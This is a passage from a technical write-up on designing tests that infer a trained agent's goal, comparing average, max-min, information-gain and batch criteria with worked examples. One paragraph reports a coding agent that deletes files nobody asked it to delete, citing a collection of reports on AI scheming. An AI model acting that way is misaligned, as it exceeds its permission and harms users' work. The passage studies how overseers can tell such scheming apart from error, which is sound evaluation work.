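| Plan | Coin–gem | Coin–end | Gem–end | Average | Worst pair | Right after 4 runs | Right after 10 runs |
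|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All P | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.427 | 0 | 65% | 67% |
| All Q | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.180 | 0.09 | 67% | 80% |
| All R | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.427 | 0 | 65% | 67% |
| Half P, half R | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.427 | 0.32 | 86% | 99% |

P scores higher than Q on both average squared difference and information gain, but it can never separate a gem-seeker from an end-seeker. However often she runs it, she has to guess between those two, so she can't be right more than two thirds of the time. Among single tests, the max-min criterion selects Q, the only one that separates every pair of goals.

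Q is still a poor choice for a single run. After one run of Q she names the right goal 53% of the time, compared with 60% for P, and Q does better than P only from the fourth run on. The plan that splits the runs between P and R is far better than either, and she finds it with the max-min criterion if she scores whole plans instead of single tests. Under that plan, the pair of goals that is hardest to tell apart has a squared difference of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for Q.

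The averaged criterion gives the split plan the same score as P alone. With fixed action probabilities, a mixed plan's averaged score is the average of its tests' scores, so it can never exceed the best single test's score. An investigator who has to fix all her runs in advance therefore cannot tell from this criterion that P fails to separate two of the goals.

Atkinson and Fedorov's version can miss this too. If she assumes the agent is the coin-seeker, P scores 0.64, the highest possible, because it separates the coin-seeker from both rivals. P is the right choice if that assumption is correct. If she assumes the agent is the end-seeker, P scores 0 and the even split is best.

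### When updating solves the problem

An investigator who sees each outcome before choosing the next test can use an average and still choose R later. Suppose she starts with P and the agent ignores the coin. The coin-seeker's probability drops to 5%, and the other two rise to 47% each. R now has an expected gain of 0.530 bits and P only 0.121, so she chooses R next.

If the agent goes to the coin instead, the probability that it is a coin-seeker rises to 82%. P then has a gain of 0.335 bits and R has 0.195, so she runs P again. The first result could be misleading, since a gem-seeker goes to the coin one time in ten. If the agent ignores the coin on the second run, she is back at equal probabilities after using two runs. On average, she names the right goal 84% of the time after two runs chosen this way, compared with 60% after two runs of P.

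She would make the same switch using the averaged squared difference if she weighted each pair by the product of the current probabilities of its two goals. With equal weights, P and R stay tied at 0.427 no matter how often the agent ignores the coin, so she has no reason to stop running P. Updating also can't help when she must choose every run before seeing any outcome, and it doesn't help a criterion that scores one run at a time find tests that only work together, like the control level and the forks.

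May and Tommasi (2011), in *Model selection and parameter estimation in non-linear nested models*, update a different set of weights. Their models form a chain, each containing the one before. Their score multiplies the design's efficiencies for separating each neighboring pair and for estimating each model's parameters. They provisionally choose a model after every round, and as the same model is chosen repeatedly, weight moves from discrimination to estimating that model's parameters. Once a model has been chosen three times in a row, estimation has 87.5% of the weight. All neighboring pairs keep equal weights, so the experimenter doesn't concentrate on the pair still in doubt.

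May and Tommasi prove that the probability of selecting the right model approaches 1 as the rounds continue. This holds even without extra weight on the doubtful pair, because the criterion is a product and any design that leaves a pair completely unseparated scores zero. The same would apply to goals. The product of the three squared differences is 0 for P, and the even split of P and R has the highest product of any plan.

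The evidence for updating in this literature is mixed. May and Tommasi cite a simulation study in which fixed designs beat an earlier sequential method for linear models. They explain that the best designs for linear models don't depend on unknown parameters, which removes one of the main reasons to update. A goal hypothesis with known action probabilities has no unknown parameters either, so the benefit of updating has to come from learning which goals are still plausible.

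### How averaging can give up a pair

Braess and Dette give an example in which the design with the best average separation can't make one of the comparisons. An experimenter wants to know whether a curve is a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. She compares the quadratic with the line and the cubic with the quadratic, giving the two comparisons equal weight. If the x² and x³ terms both have a coefficient of 1, the optimal design puts a quarter of the runs at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. But a quadratic can fit any three points exactly, so this design can't tell a cubic from a quadratic.

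The cause is a difference in scale. Over this range, the largest misfit any design can produce is 0.25 between the quadratic and the line, but only 0.0625 between the cubic and the quadratic. The experimenter therefore maximizes the sum by optimizing the design for the first comparison alone. If the cubic coefficient is 4 instead of 1, the optimal design has four points, at −1, −0.48, 0.48 and 1. This design is about 99% efficient for detecting the cubic, but only 55% efficient for detecting the quadratic.

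One remedy is to choose the design whose lowest efficiency across the comparisons is highest. For the three curves, this design puts 3 of every 14 runs at each end and 4 each at −0.35 and 0.35. It is 75% efficient for both comparisons, whatever the coefficients are.

### Max-min designs as averages with hidden weights

Tommasi, Rodríguez-Díaz and López-Fidalgo (2023), in *An equivalence theorem for design optimality with respect to a multi-objective criterion*, prove that a max-min design over pairs also maximizes a weighted average, as a max-min design over parameter values does. Only comparisons that tie for the lowest efficiency have positive weight. For the three curves, the comparison of the quadratic with the line has a weight of two thirds, and the comparison of the cubic with the quadratic has a weight of one third.

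For the three goals, the weights are one half each on the coin–end and gem–end pairs and zero on the coin–gem pair. With these weights, P and R both have an average squared difference of 0.32 and Q has 0.225, so no mixture can exceed 0.32. This proves that the even split is the best max-min plan. P alone also scores 0.32 on this average, so we can use the weights to check the max-min plan but not to find it.

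Tommasi and her co-authors apply the theorem to toxicology, where a response declines as the dose increases. The simplest model is an exponential decay. The others add a shape parameter, a floor below which the response can't fall, or both. There are four comparisons, each testing one added parameter. An earlier numerical search had produced a four-dose design with efficiencies of 70.5%, 68.2%, 87.1% and 68.2% for these comparisons. They used the theorem to confirm that this design was optimal, with weights of 0.574 and 0.426 on the two comparisons at 68.2%. The other two comparisons have zero weight, but their efficiencies are higher than this minimum.

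The check is useful because a max-min design is hard to recognize. In another of their examples, the aim was to estimate four parameters of a curve for laboratory immunoassays. One candidate design had its two lowest efficiencies tied at 47.8%, which looked like a solution, but no set of weights satisfied the theorem. The true optimum had three efficiencies tied at 49.7%.

Long lists of rivals also produce many pairs to compare. Tommasi (2024), in *Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination*, describes a criterion from a 2015 paper with Martín-Martín and López-Fidalgo that avoids comparing every pair. The experimenter builds one extended model that contains all the rivals as special cases, treats it as true, and compares each rival with it. The experimenter then chooses the design that maximizes the lowest KL-efficiency among those comparisons. Ten rivals need 10 comparisons this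 way instead of 45.

Tommasi illustrates the search for a max-min design with three logistic models for a yes-or-no outcome. Putting all the runs at x = 0, as in the logistic example of Aletti and colleagues, is 100% efficient against two of the models but useless against the third, which has an adjustable constant. A design with three settings is 62.8% efficient against two of the models and 61.1% against the other, so it isn't the max-min design either.

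For goals, the extended model could be an agent that values the coin, the gem and the end to different degrees. But a test that separates every goal from this mixed agent may not separate the goals from each other. If the mixed agent goes to the coin half the time in test P, its squared difference from each of the three pure goals is 0.16, yet the test doesn't separate the gem-seeker from the end-seeker.

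### Two goals that hardly differ

The max-min criterion can use up most of the runs on a distinction that doesn't matter. Suppose the investigator replaces the gem-seeker with a wall-seeker, which behaves almost exactly like an end-seeker. P still gives 0.9 for the coin-seeker and 0.1 for each of the others. Only S separates the wall-seeker from the end-seeker. In S, they go left with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the coin-seeker goes left half the time.

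| Criterion | Share of runs for P | Share of runs for S |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference | 100% | 0% |
| Product of squared differences | 66% | 34% |
| Lowest efficiency | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest squared difference | 4% | 96% |

With 100 runs, the plan in the last row makes sense if she needs all three distinctions equally. She would confuse the wall-seeker with the end-seeker about 2% of the time using the 96 runs of S, and misjudge a coin-seeker about 3% of the time using the 4 runs of P. But if she would retrain both the wall-seeker and the end-seeker, the runs of S are wasted, and nine runs of P would lead her to the right decision more than 999 times in 1,000.

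Using efficiencies only reduces the problem, because half the runs still go to S. Using the average has the opposite fault, because it puts all 100 runs on P even though the last 90 add almost nothing.

If two goals predict the same behavior in every available test, the lowest squared difference is zero for every plan, so the max-min criterion can't rank the plans. Before using it, she should merge goals that no test can separate, along with any that lead to the same decision. With expected information gain, she can leave them on the list and decide later. Once P has ruled out the coin-seeker, a run of S has an expected gain of 0.029 bits, and she can judge whether S is worth running.

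### Simulated planners in Mouselab

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) compared average and worst-case measures on simulated agents in Mouselab, a task for studying how people plan. The agent faces a tree of hidden rewards, pays to reveal some of them, and then chooses a path from the root to a leaf. The simulated planners looked one, two or three steps ahead, could remember two revealed rewards, and chose by the softmax rule with β = 2. The goal was to find which of five trees would best show how far ahead a planner looks.

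The table gives the results for five playthroughs per dataset. The worst-pair figure is the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two planning depths. The last two columns show how often exact Bayesian inference picked the right planning depth in a small recovery check and in a larger set of simulations.

| Levels in the tree | Information gain | Worst pair | Right in the recovery check | Right in the larger simulations |
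|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.117 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.394 | 0.002 | 67% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.183 | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.522 | 0.001 | 67% | 72% |

The six-level tree has the highest information gain, but its worst pair is almost inseparable, and recovery was only 67% correct in the check. The five-level tree has the most separable worst pair, and its recovery was 100% correct. Dubey and colleagues conclude that maximizing information gain is not the same as maximizing recovery from limited data.

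The recovery check is weak evidence for the worst-pair measure. Its results come only in thirds, which suggests one dataset for each planning depth, so 67% and 100% would differ by a single dataset. In the larger simulations, the six-level tree was slightly better. The worst-pair figure is also unstable, since it is 0.338 for the six-level tree in another recovery check in the same paper, with 100% correct. When Dubey and colleagues varied memory as well as planning depth, which made six kinds of planner, the five-level tree scored better than the four-level one on both measures. With the five-level tree, the right kind of planner was identified 88% of the time over 120 simulated datasets, compared with 80% for the four-level tree.

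Dubey and colleagues compared only five trees, or eight when they added trees with three branches at each node, and information gain mostly rose with the depth of the tree. So few options leave little room for the measures to disagree. In the check that gave 0.338, the hardest planners to separate were those looking two and three steps ahead in the six-level tree, and those looking one and two steps ahead in the five-level tree. Using both trees might therefore separate all three planners, as P and R together do for the three goals. Dubey and colleagues suggest choosing each tree based on the results so far, but did not test this.

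## When rationality and competence are unknown

Dubey and colleagues knew that the simulated planners in Mouselab all chose with β = 2. An investigator who meets a trained agent usually doesn't know its β, or how well it can jump, climb or follow instructions. These are nuisance parameters, like the right-mover's jump rate. An agent that misses the coin may not want it, or may want it and be clumsy.

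### How β can hide the goal

Suppose an agent stands at a fork with two coins and one gem on the left and nothing on the right. A coin-seeker that values each coin at 1 rates left above right by 2, and a gem-seeker that values each gem at 1 rates left above right by 1. Under the softmax rule, the probability of going left depends only on β times that gap. A coin-seeker with β = 1 goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and so does a gem-seeker with β = 2. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 2 under either goal, an investigator who uses only this fork can't identify the goal correctly more than 75% of the time, however many runs she does.

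Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in two-player games, where careful players with little at stake behave exactly like careless players with a lot at stake. They show that an observer can recover both the rewards and the players' rationality if she knows the overall size of the rewards, the players don't choose uniformly at random, and the game varies enough to separate the rewards' components. If she assumes the wrong size, her estimate of their rationality is off by the same factor, but she still recovers the relative importance of the rewards correctly.

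Other papers fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the reward weights add up to 1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to language models, sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Its method also requires at least one choice between options of unequal expected value.

An investigator sets a scale for each goal when she writes down its values, but a coin-seeker may not care about a coin as much as a gem-seeker cares about a gem. She can avoid comparing the two scales by running a second fork with one coin and one gem on the left, where the first had two coins and one gem. A coin-seeker's log-odds of going left halve between the first fork and the second, whatever its β, while a gem-seeker's stay the same. Only an agent with β = 0 behaves the same way under both goals, because its choices don't depend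 on its goal.

### Fixing β, averaging over it or minimizing over it

The simplest approach is to assume a value for β. Suppose the agent's true β is 2.2, so that in test B, where the coin and the end are on opposite sides, it goes to its goal 90% of the time. If the investigator assumes β = 4.6, a single run takes her from even odds to 99% confidence. If she stops there, she is wrong one time in ten. If she assumes β = 1.1, she needs one side to lead by five runs to reach 99%. That takes about six runs on average, and she is wrong less than one time in 50,000.

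Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry when they inferred simulated people's rewards from their choices. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, so they recommend erring on the low side. Erring low works for test B because the two goals favor opposite choices, so β affects only the strength of the evidence. It doesn't work at the fork with two coins and a gem. If the agent is a gem-seeker with β = 2 and she assumes β = 1, she expects a gem-seeker to choose the branch with the coins and gem with probability 0.73 and a coin-seeker to choose it with probability 0.88. The agent will choose it with probability 0.88, so she will grow more confident that it is a coin-seeker.

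Averaging over β avoids committing to one value. Jones and Meng describe how to do this in hypothesis testing by integrating out the nuisance parameters separately under each hypothesis. Suppose β is equally likely to be 2.2 or 0, and the agent goes to the coin three times running in test B. With β fixed at 2.2, the odds are 729 to 1 for the coin-seeker. Averaged over β, the probability of these three runs is (0.729 + 0.125)/2 = 0.427 for a coin-seeker and (0.001 + 0.125)/2 = 0.063 for an end-seeker, so the odds are only about 7 to 1. The average must be over the whole series at once, because one agent with one β produced all three runs. Averaging separately for each run would give 13 to 1.

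Averaging also lets her judge a plan before running it. *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2025) averages the power of the final test over a prior on all the unknowns. The result is her average chance of success, which can be high even if the plan fails for some value of β.

KL-optimality instead evaluates the rival goal at whichever β fits best. In test B, a coin-seeker goes to the coin 90% of the time. An end-seeker comes closest to this at β = 0, where it chooses at random and goes to the coin half the time, so the separation falls from 2.54 to 0.53 bits per run. Two of the other coin tests lose all their separation. The table treats the coin-seeker as true and gives its KL divergence from the end-seeker, in bits.

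| Test | End-seeker's β fixed | End-seeker's β free |
|---|---|---|
| B: coin and end on opposite sides | 2.54 | 0.53 |
| C: coin slightly off the path | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| D: coin down a long detour | 5.10 | 0 |
| E: coin on a high ledge | 0.40 | 0 |

Test D had the highest score, but its score is now zero because a careless enough end-seeker takes the detour 30% of the time, just as a coin-seeker does. The one-in-a-million guess therefore no longer matters. Minimizing over β keeps the investigator from choosing test D, which the Box–Hill bound wrongly favored, but it may be too pessimistic if she has good reason to think the agent is competent. The result also depends on requiring β to be at least 0. If negative values were allowed, an end-seeker with β = −2.2 would avoid the end and go to the coin 90% of the time, and the separation in test B would also be zero.

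The best simulation evidence that it helps to account for unknown parameters comes from chemistry. Hoffmann's *Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments* compared criteria on rival models of a reaction between carbon monoxide and water vapor. In most cases, the criteria that accounted for parameter uncertainty beat Hunter and Reiner's squared difference, which ignores it. The popular Box–Hill approximation was surprisingly inefficient, particularly with three or more models.

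Hoffmann also points out that the usual formula for parameter uncertainty assumes that the model is correct or close to linear, but most of the rival models in such a comparison must be wrong. His replacement was more accurate except when there was little data. An investigator with only a few runs would therefore do better to try several values of β than to rely on an estimated margin of error.

### Calibration tests

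The remaining option is to learn β along with the goal. In a calibration test, the best action is the same for every goal on the list, so results vary only with how well the agent carries it out. For example, if the coin and the end are both on the left of a fork, a coin-seeker and an end-seeker with the same β go left equally often.

Calibrating first can yield less information about the goal than repeating the test. Suppose again that β is equally likely to be 2.2 or 0. One calibration run followed by one run of test B has an expected gain of 0.14 bits about the goal, compared with 0.19 bits for two runs of test B. A trip to the coin favors the coin-seeker at any positive β, so the investigator loses little by not knowing β exactly.

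A separate test of competence is more useful when an incompetent agent behaves like one with a different goal. Suppose the coin is on a high ledge and half of all agents can't climb. A coin-seeker that can climb reaches the coin 90% of the time, and for simplicity, an end-seeker never goes up for it. If the agent stays on the ground five times in a row, the probability that it is a coin-seeker falls from 1/2 to 1/3. More runs won't lower it further, because a coin-seeker that can't climb would also stay on the ground every time.

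The investigator then puts the end of the level on the ledge beside the coin, so that either goal requires climbing. If the agent climbs, the odds that it is an end-seeker rise to 100,000 to 1. This calibration run shows only that the agent can climb, but that makes the five earlier failures strong evidence. If the agent instead stays on the ground, the odds return to nearly even and the investigator needs a test without climbing.

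Before any other run, the calibration level has an expected gain of zero bits about the goal, so an investigator who scores each test by itself starts with the coin on the ledge, which has an expected gain of 0.27 bits. If the agent stays on the ground in that run, she will choose the calibration level next, because its expected gain is now 0.12 bits, against 0.04 for another run at the ledge. The first run has linked her beliefs about the goal and about climbing, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. This greedy selection keeps skipping calibration when none of the tests it selects creates such a link, as happened with the agent whose controls might be reversed. She can guard against this by scoring a calibration test and a goal test as a pair. Here the pair has an expected gain of 0.36 bits, against 0.31 for two runs at the ledge.

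To calibrate β, Ghosal and colleagues asked simulated people to act on four known reward functions, five times each, and chose the β that best explained the answers. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more answers. When the simulated people were very noisy, estimating β this way did much better than assuming β = 1 and about as well as knowing the true value.

The best type of question also depended on β. Asking for a demonstration was most informative when people were highly rational, but asking them to choose between two movements was better when they were erratic, because a careless person with many options often picks an uninformative one. In a study with seven people, estimating β helped most when the robot also chose its own questions.

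That procedure requires someone to adopt a known reward, which an investigator can't usually ask of a trained agent. She can instead calibrate on a test where all the candidate goals agree, because she doesn't need to know which goal the agent has. But that test has to be about as difficult as the goal test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes models in which β differs from person to person and from question to question. An agent that walks reliably toward an exit may still be very bad at climbing, and a calibration run on flat ground won't reveal that.

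Calibration also works badly when the agent's mistakes aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were too optimistic about the results of their actions. The best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, and fitting it was no better than assuming β = 1. Fitting β did help with simulated short-sighted people, but it often still did much worse than knowing the bias itself.

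### Learning about everything

An investigator who has seen the value of calibration might decide to maximize her expected information about the goal and β together. This total splits into two parts:

Gain about goal and β = gain about the goal + gain about β once the goal is known

*Optimal experimental design* gives the criterion for scoring only the information about the goal, while still averaging over everything unknown. With β equally likely to be 2.2 or 0, test B gains 0.266 bits in total, of which 0.119 are about the goal. The calibration fork, which has the coin and the end on the same side, gains 0.147 bits, none of them about the goal. Test C gains only 0.015 bits, half of them about the goal. The total gain rates the calibration fork about ten times as high as test C, even for an investigator who has time for only one run and would learn nothing about the goal from the fork. Borth's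 total-entropy criterion has the same fault.

Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, give an example in which trying to learn about two unknown numbers, θ and η, yields less information about θ, the only one that matters. The experimenter chooses a setting d between 0 and 1. One instrument measures dθ and the other measures (1 − d)η, each with the same noise. Setting d = 1 is best for learning about θ, but maximizing the information about both numbers leads to d = 1/2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, that choice lowers the information about θ from 3.33 to 2.35 bits.

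Their formula also implies a worse result that they don't discuss. When the noise variance exceeds 1/8, the total is highest at both d = 0 and d = 1, so an experimenter who follows the formula might measure only η.

Information about the parameters can still be useful early on. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that has to find a hidden rule by experiment, much as an investigator has to find a goal. The agent faces three colored balls and can look at only one at a time. It chooses a color and learns whether the choice was correct. Under the true rule, the correct color was the left ball's if the center ball was red, the right ball's if the center ball was blue, and green if the center ball was green. The agent started with 81 candidate rules and accepted one when the odds in its favor exceeded about 9 million to 1.

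Friston and colleagues gave the agent three reasons to look or choose: learning the colors of the balls, learning the probabilities that connect situations to feedback, and learning which rule is true. With all three, it found the rule on trial 18 of one game. When they removed the information gain about rules and replayed the game with the same balls, two rules were still unresolved after 32 trials. Learning the probabilities had ruled out many implausible rules but hadn't led the agent to the choices that would distinguish the last two.

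The unresolved pair comes from a single game. Friston and colleagues also ran 64 games with and without the information gains about both rules and probabilities, and having both cut the average time to find the rule from 28.5 to 19.4 trials. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gain about rules. The simulation also favors learning parameters more than a test of goals would, because each rule is itself a pattern in the probabilities that the agent was learning. In a test of goals, an investigator can learn an agent's β and still have no idea of its goal.

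### Can behavior separate a goal from incompetence?

Calibration works only if the investigator has some idea of how an agent can fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has no such idea. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. For every reward function and every pattern of behavior, some planner connects the two, so even an observer who could predict the agent's behavior in every situation couldn't work out what it wanted.

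Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't identify its goal, because a planner that pursues a reward and a planner that pursues the opposite reward badly are almost equally simple. An agent that goes to the coin may want it, or may hate it and always do the reverse of what it wants. Other simple explanations are just as unhelpful, such as that the agent values nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. They also conjecture, with support they call mostly qualitative, that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than these. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which she can't get from observation alone.

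The softmax rule with β of at least 0 is such an assumption. It excludes the agent that hates the coin and runs toward it, so test B keeps a separation of 0.53 bits. A less restrictive model can lose that separation. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a choice depends on the difference in reward, how much attention the chooser pays to it, and a default leaning unrelated to reward. Every reward function then fits any set of observed choice frequencies, so neither a prior nor more data of the same kind can identify the right one.

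An investigator who can change the situation can learn more. Suppose an agent goes left 88% of the time at a fork with the coin on the left and the end on the right, so its log-odds of going left are 2. It may be a coin-seeker that rates left 1 higher than right and has a leaning of 1 toward the left, or an end-seeker that rates left 1 lower and has a leaning of 3. If the investigator swaps the coin and the end, the coin-seeker goes left 50% of the time and the end-seeker 98%. This test works as long as the leaning stays toward the left when the coin moves, which is again an assumption about how the agent can fail.

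### Competence in trained agents

The same confusion arises with AI agents in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. When in doubt, the paper's scoring method treats such cases as ordinary error, which is in effect a prior in favor of incompetence. For some kinds of behavior, that prior becomes harder to justify as agents become more capable. An investigator who can rerun the agent could give it an equally difficult instruction that would serve every goal she is considering. If the agent reliably follows that instruction, misunderstanding becomes a less likely explanation for the deleted files.

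Some evidence suggests that competence and goal pursuit can be measured separately in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work by Everitt and colleagues, who measured how far a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. They found that this tendency differs from task performance and that it carries over between tasks. But their measure requires a known goal, which an investigator choosing tests is still trying to identify.

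The investigator can also do without β and learn how an agent with each goal actually behaves, mistakes included. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) trains one policy for each candidate goal on demonstrations, then checks which policy best matches the agent's behavior so far. Compared with methods that assume optimal behavior, this raised the F1 score, a measure of recognition accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5 when the agents had a systematic bias and by about 0.1 to 0.3 when they were suboptimal without such a bias. The investigator needs demonstrations from agents whose goals she knows and who make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent she is testing.

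## Choosing several tests to run at once

An investigator who has a trained agent as a program can copy it and run twenty levels overnight, instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next level. She then has to choose a batch, a set of tests whose outcomes she sees only at the end. The obvious method of scoring each test by itself and taking the top scorers can choose a poor batch, even when the batch has only two tests.

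Of the two levels for telling a coin-seeker, a gem-seeker and an end-seeker apart, P has the coin on a side platform and R has a gem there. If R is a little harder, so that a gem-seeker reaches the gem only 80% of the time, P has an expected information gain of 0.479 bits and R has 0.365. If the investigator also has a mirror image of P, the two highest-scoring levels are P and its mirror image, but neither can tell a gem-seeker from an end-seeker. That pair yields 0.678 bits, while P and R together yield 0.786.

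### The information in a batch

Expected information gain extends to a batch if the investigator treats the whole list of outcomes as one outcome:

Gain(batch) = H(o₁, …, o_b) − Σᵢ πᵢ·Σⱼ H(oⱼ | Hᵢ)

As with a single test, the second term removes the agent's own randomness. This term is a sum over the runs because the runs are independent once the goal is known.

If she runs test B twice, with the coin and the end on opposite sides, the agent goes to the coin both times with probability 0.41, to the end both times with probability 0.41, and once to each with probability 0.09 for either order. The pair of outcomes has an entropy of 1.680 bits, of which 0.938 come from the agent's randomness, so the joint gain is 0.742 bits. The two single scores add up to 1.062 bits, and the difference of 0.320 bits is the batch's redundancy.

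*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves a general identity for this gap. For two tests, the gap equals the mutual information between the outcomes, or how much the first outcome would help her predict the second.

| Batch of two | Sum of single scores | Joint gain | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B twice | 1.062 | 0.742 | 0.320 |
| B and D (long detour) | 0.700 | 0.608 | 0.092 |
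| B and E (high ledge) | 0.588 | 0.554 | 0.034 |
| B and C (coin slightly off the path) | 0.560 | 0.542 | 0.019 |
| B twice, agent that never strays | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For a stochastic agent, running B twice is the best of the four batches, even though it is the most redundant. A rule against duplicates would lose the investigator 0.134 bits and lead her to test D, with its one-in-a-million guess. If the agent always follows its goal, the second run adds nothing because the first already shows which goal it has. A repeat also adds nothing if she runs the same program with the same random seed.

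### Building a batch greedily

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, extended BALD from single tests to batches. Their method builds the batch before anyone runs a test:

1. Start with an empty batch.
2. For each available test, calculate the joint gain of the batch so far plus that test.
3. Add the test that gives the highest joint gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

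The joint gain provably has diminishing returns, meaning that a test never adds more to a large batch than to a smaller batch contained in it. By a classic theorem, the greedy batch therefore has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain of the best batch of the same size.

The proof requires test outcomes to be independent once the hypothesis is known. This fails for the agent with possibly reversed controls if the investigator counts only information about which object the agent wants. The control level and a fork then have negative redundancy, meaning that together they give more information than the sum of what each gives alone. Greedy construction misses the pair because it adds one test at a time.

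The joint gain also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible outcome lists grows exponentially with the size of the batch. Ten tests have 1,024 possible lists if each test has two outcomes, and ten billion if each has ten. Kirsch and his co-authors enumerate every list for roughly the first four tests in a batch, then estimate the entropy from 10,000 random samples. Repeating a test reduces the computation because the order of its outcomes doesn't matter. For example, ten runs divided equally between two levels, with two possible outcomes per run, have only 36 distinct results.

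The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A neural network learned to read the digits and could request labels for ten images at a time. The training set included extra copies of every image, with a little noise added. The measure was how many labels the network needed to reach 90% accuracy.

| Extra copies of each image | Top ten BALD scores | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
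| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

When the dataset included two extra copies of each image, choosing the ten highest-scoring images worked worse than choosing at random. On the dataset without copies, choosing ten images at a time with BatchBALD worked nearly as well as choosing one at a time and took much less total time.

The algorithm removes each image from the pool after choosing it. This makes sense for images, because asking for the digit in the same picture twice gets the same answer. An investigator of stochastic agents should leave every level in the pool, because an agent may act differently when it repeats a level.

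*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) criticizes BatchBALD because it can still pick near-identical points where outcomes are noisy. Picking such points may be right for a stochastic agent, as it is with test B. But the criticism applies if each agent always does the same thing in a given level, because repeated runs then add nothing.

### Cheaper substitutes

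A simple way to discourage redundancy is to add up the tests' individual scores and subtract a penalty for each pair of similar tests. If the penalty is the mutual information between the two outcomes, the score is exact for a batch of two but too low for larger batches. Three runs of B would score 1.593 − 3 × 0.320 = 0.63 bits, when the true joint gain is 0.86. The third run would wrongly appear to reduce the information gained.

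Determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favor varied sets, apply the penalty for similarity by multiplication. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) gives each test a score q and each pair of tests a similarity s. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing tests 1 and 2 as a batch is proportional to q₁²·q₂²·(1 − s²). In four simulated robot tasks, where the learner inferred a reward function from a person's choices, picking an approximately most probable batch significantly outperformed the four competing methods in all but one comparison, where the difference wasn't significant.

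Two runs of the same level have a similarity of 1, so a batch containing both has zero probability, and this method never repeats B. The investigator could set the similarity between repeats below 1, but she would have to guess a number that she can get directly from the joint gain. The guarantee is also weak, since it allows a chosen batch of ten to be about 22,000 times less probable than the best one.

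In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) score each test individually, then choose a batch at random, giving higher-scoring tests a better chance. Choosing ten images from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds, compared with 566 seconds for BatchBALD. Choosing 500 also took 0.2 seconds, compared with more than eight hours for BatchBALD. On a set of digits with repeated copies, two of the three random versions almost matched BatchBALD. The random versions sample without replacement, so an investigator who wants to repeat a test within a batch would have to change the sampling.

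Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) start from the final decision in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, adapting the edge-cutting of EC² and ECED to batches. They draw an edge between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses' predictions differ on more than a chosen share of situations, so separating hypotheses that behave almost alike adds nothing to a batch's score. They build batches of fewer than 50 tests greedily. For larger batches, they group tests by how much their scores overlap and take one test from each group. On images of clothing, in batches of ten, their method beat random choice but BatchBALD did not. On photographs of house numbers, in batches of 1,000, their method did about as well as randomized choice.

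Their formula omits the offset that ECED uses to give uninformative tests a score of zero. For example, a level where the agent takes the upper route 70% of the time whatever its goal is uninformative, but under their formula it removes about 24% of the edge weight, compared with 15% for test D. An investigator who uses this method should put the offset back.

These shortcuts were designed for pools of thousands of images. With five levels and a few goals, a computer can calculate the exact joint gain of every batch of ten almost instantly.

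### Rounding a design measure to a batch

T-optimal and KL-optimal designs already allow for repeats, because a design measure gives each test a share of the runs. The enzyme design, with shares of 39%, 39% and 22%, becomes four, four and two runs in a batch of ten. For the jumping levels, the optimal design splits runs equally between "coin overhead" and "nothing overhead". In a batch of five, the best split is three and two, which keeps 96% of the optimal score per run. In a batch of three, a split of two and one keeps 89% of it.

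Small shares need more care. To separate a coin-seeker, a wall-seeker and an end-seeker, the plan with the highest lowest squared difference gave 4% of the runs to P and 96% to S. In a batch of ten, P is due 0.4 runs. If the investigator rounds that to zero, the worst pair's score falls to 26% of the optimum. If she runs P once and S nine times, it stays at 94%. She can avoid the problem as follows:

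1. Give every test in the design one run.
2. Divide the remaining runs in proportion to the shares, rounding up the largest fractions first.
3. Calculate the score of the result, and check whether moving a single run improves it.

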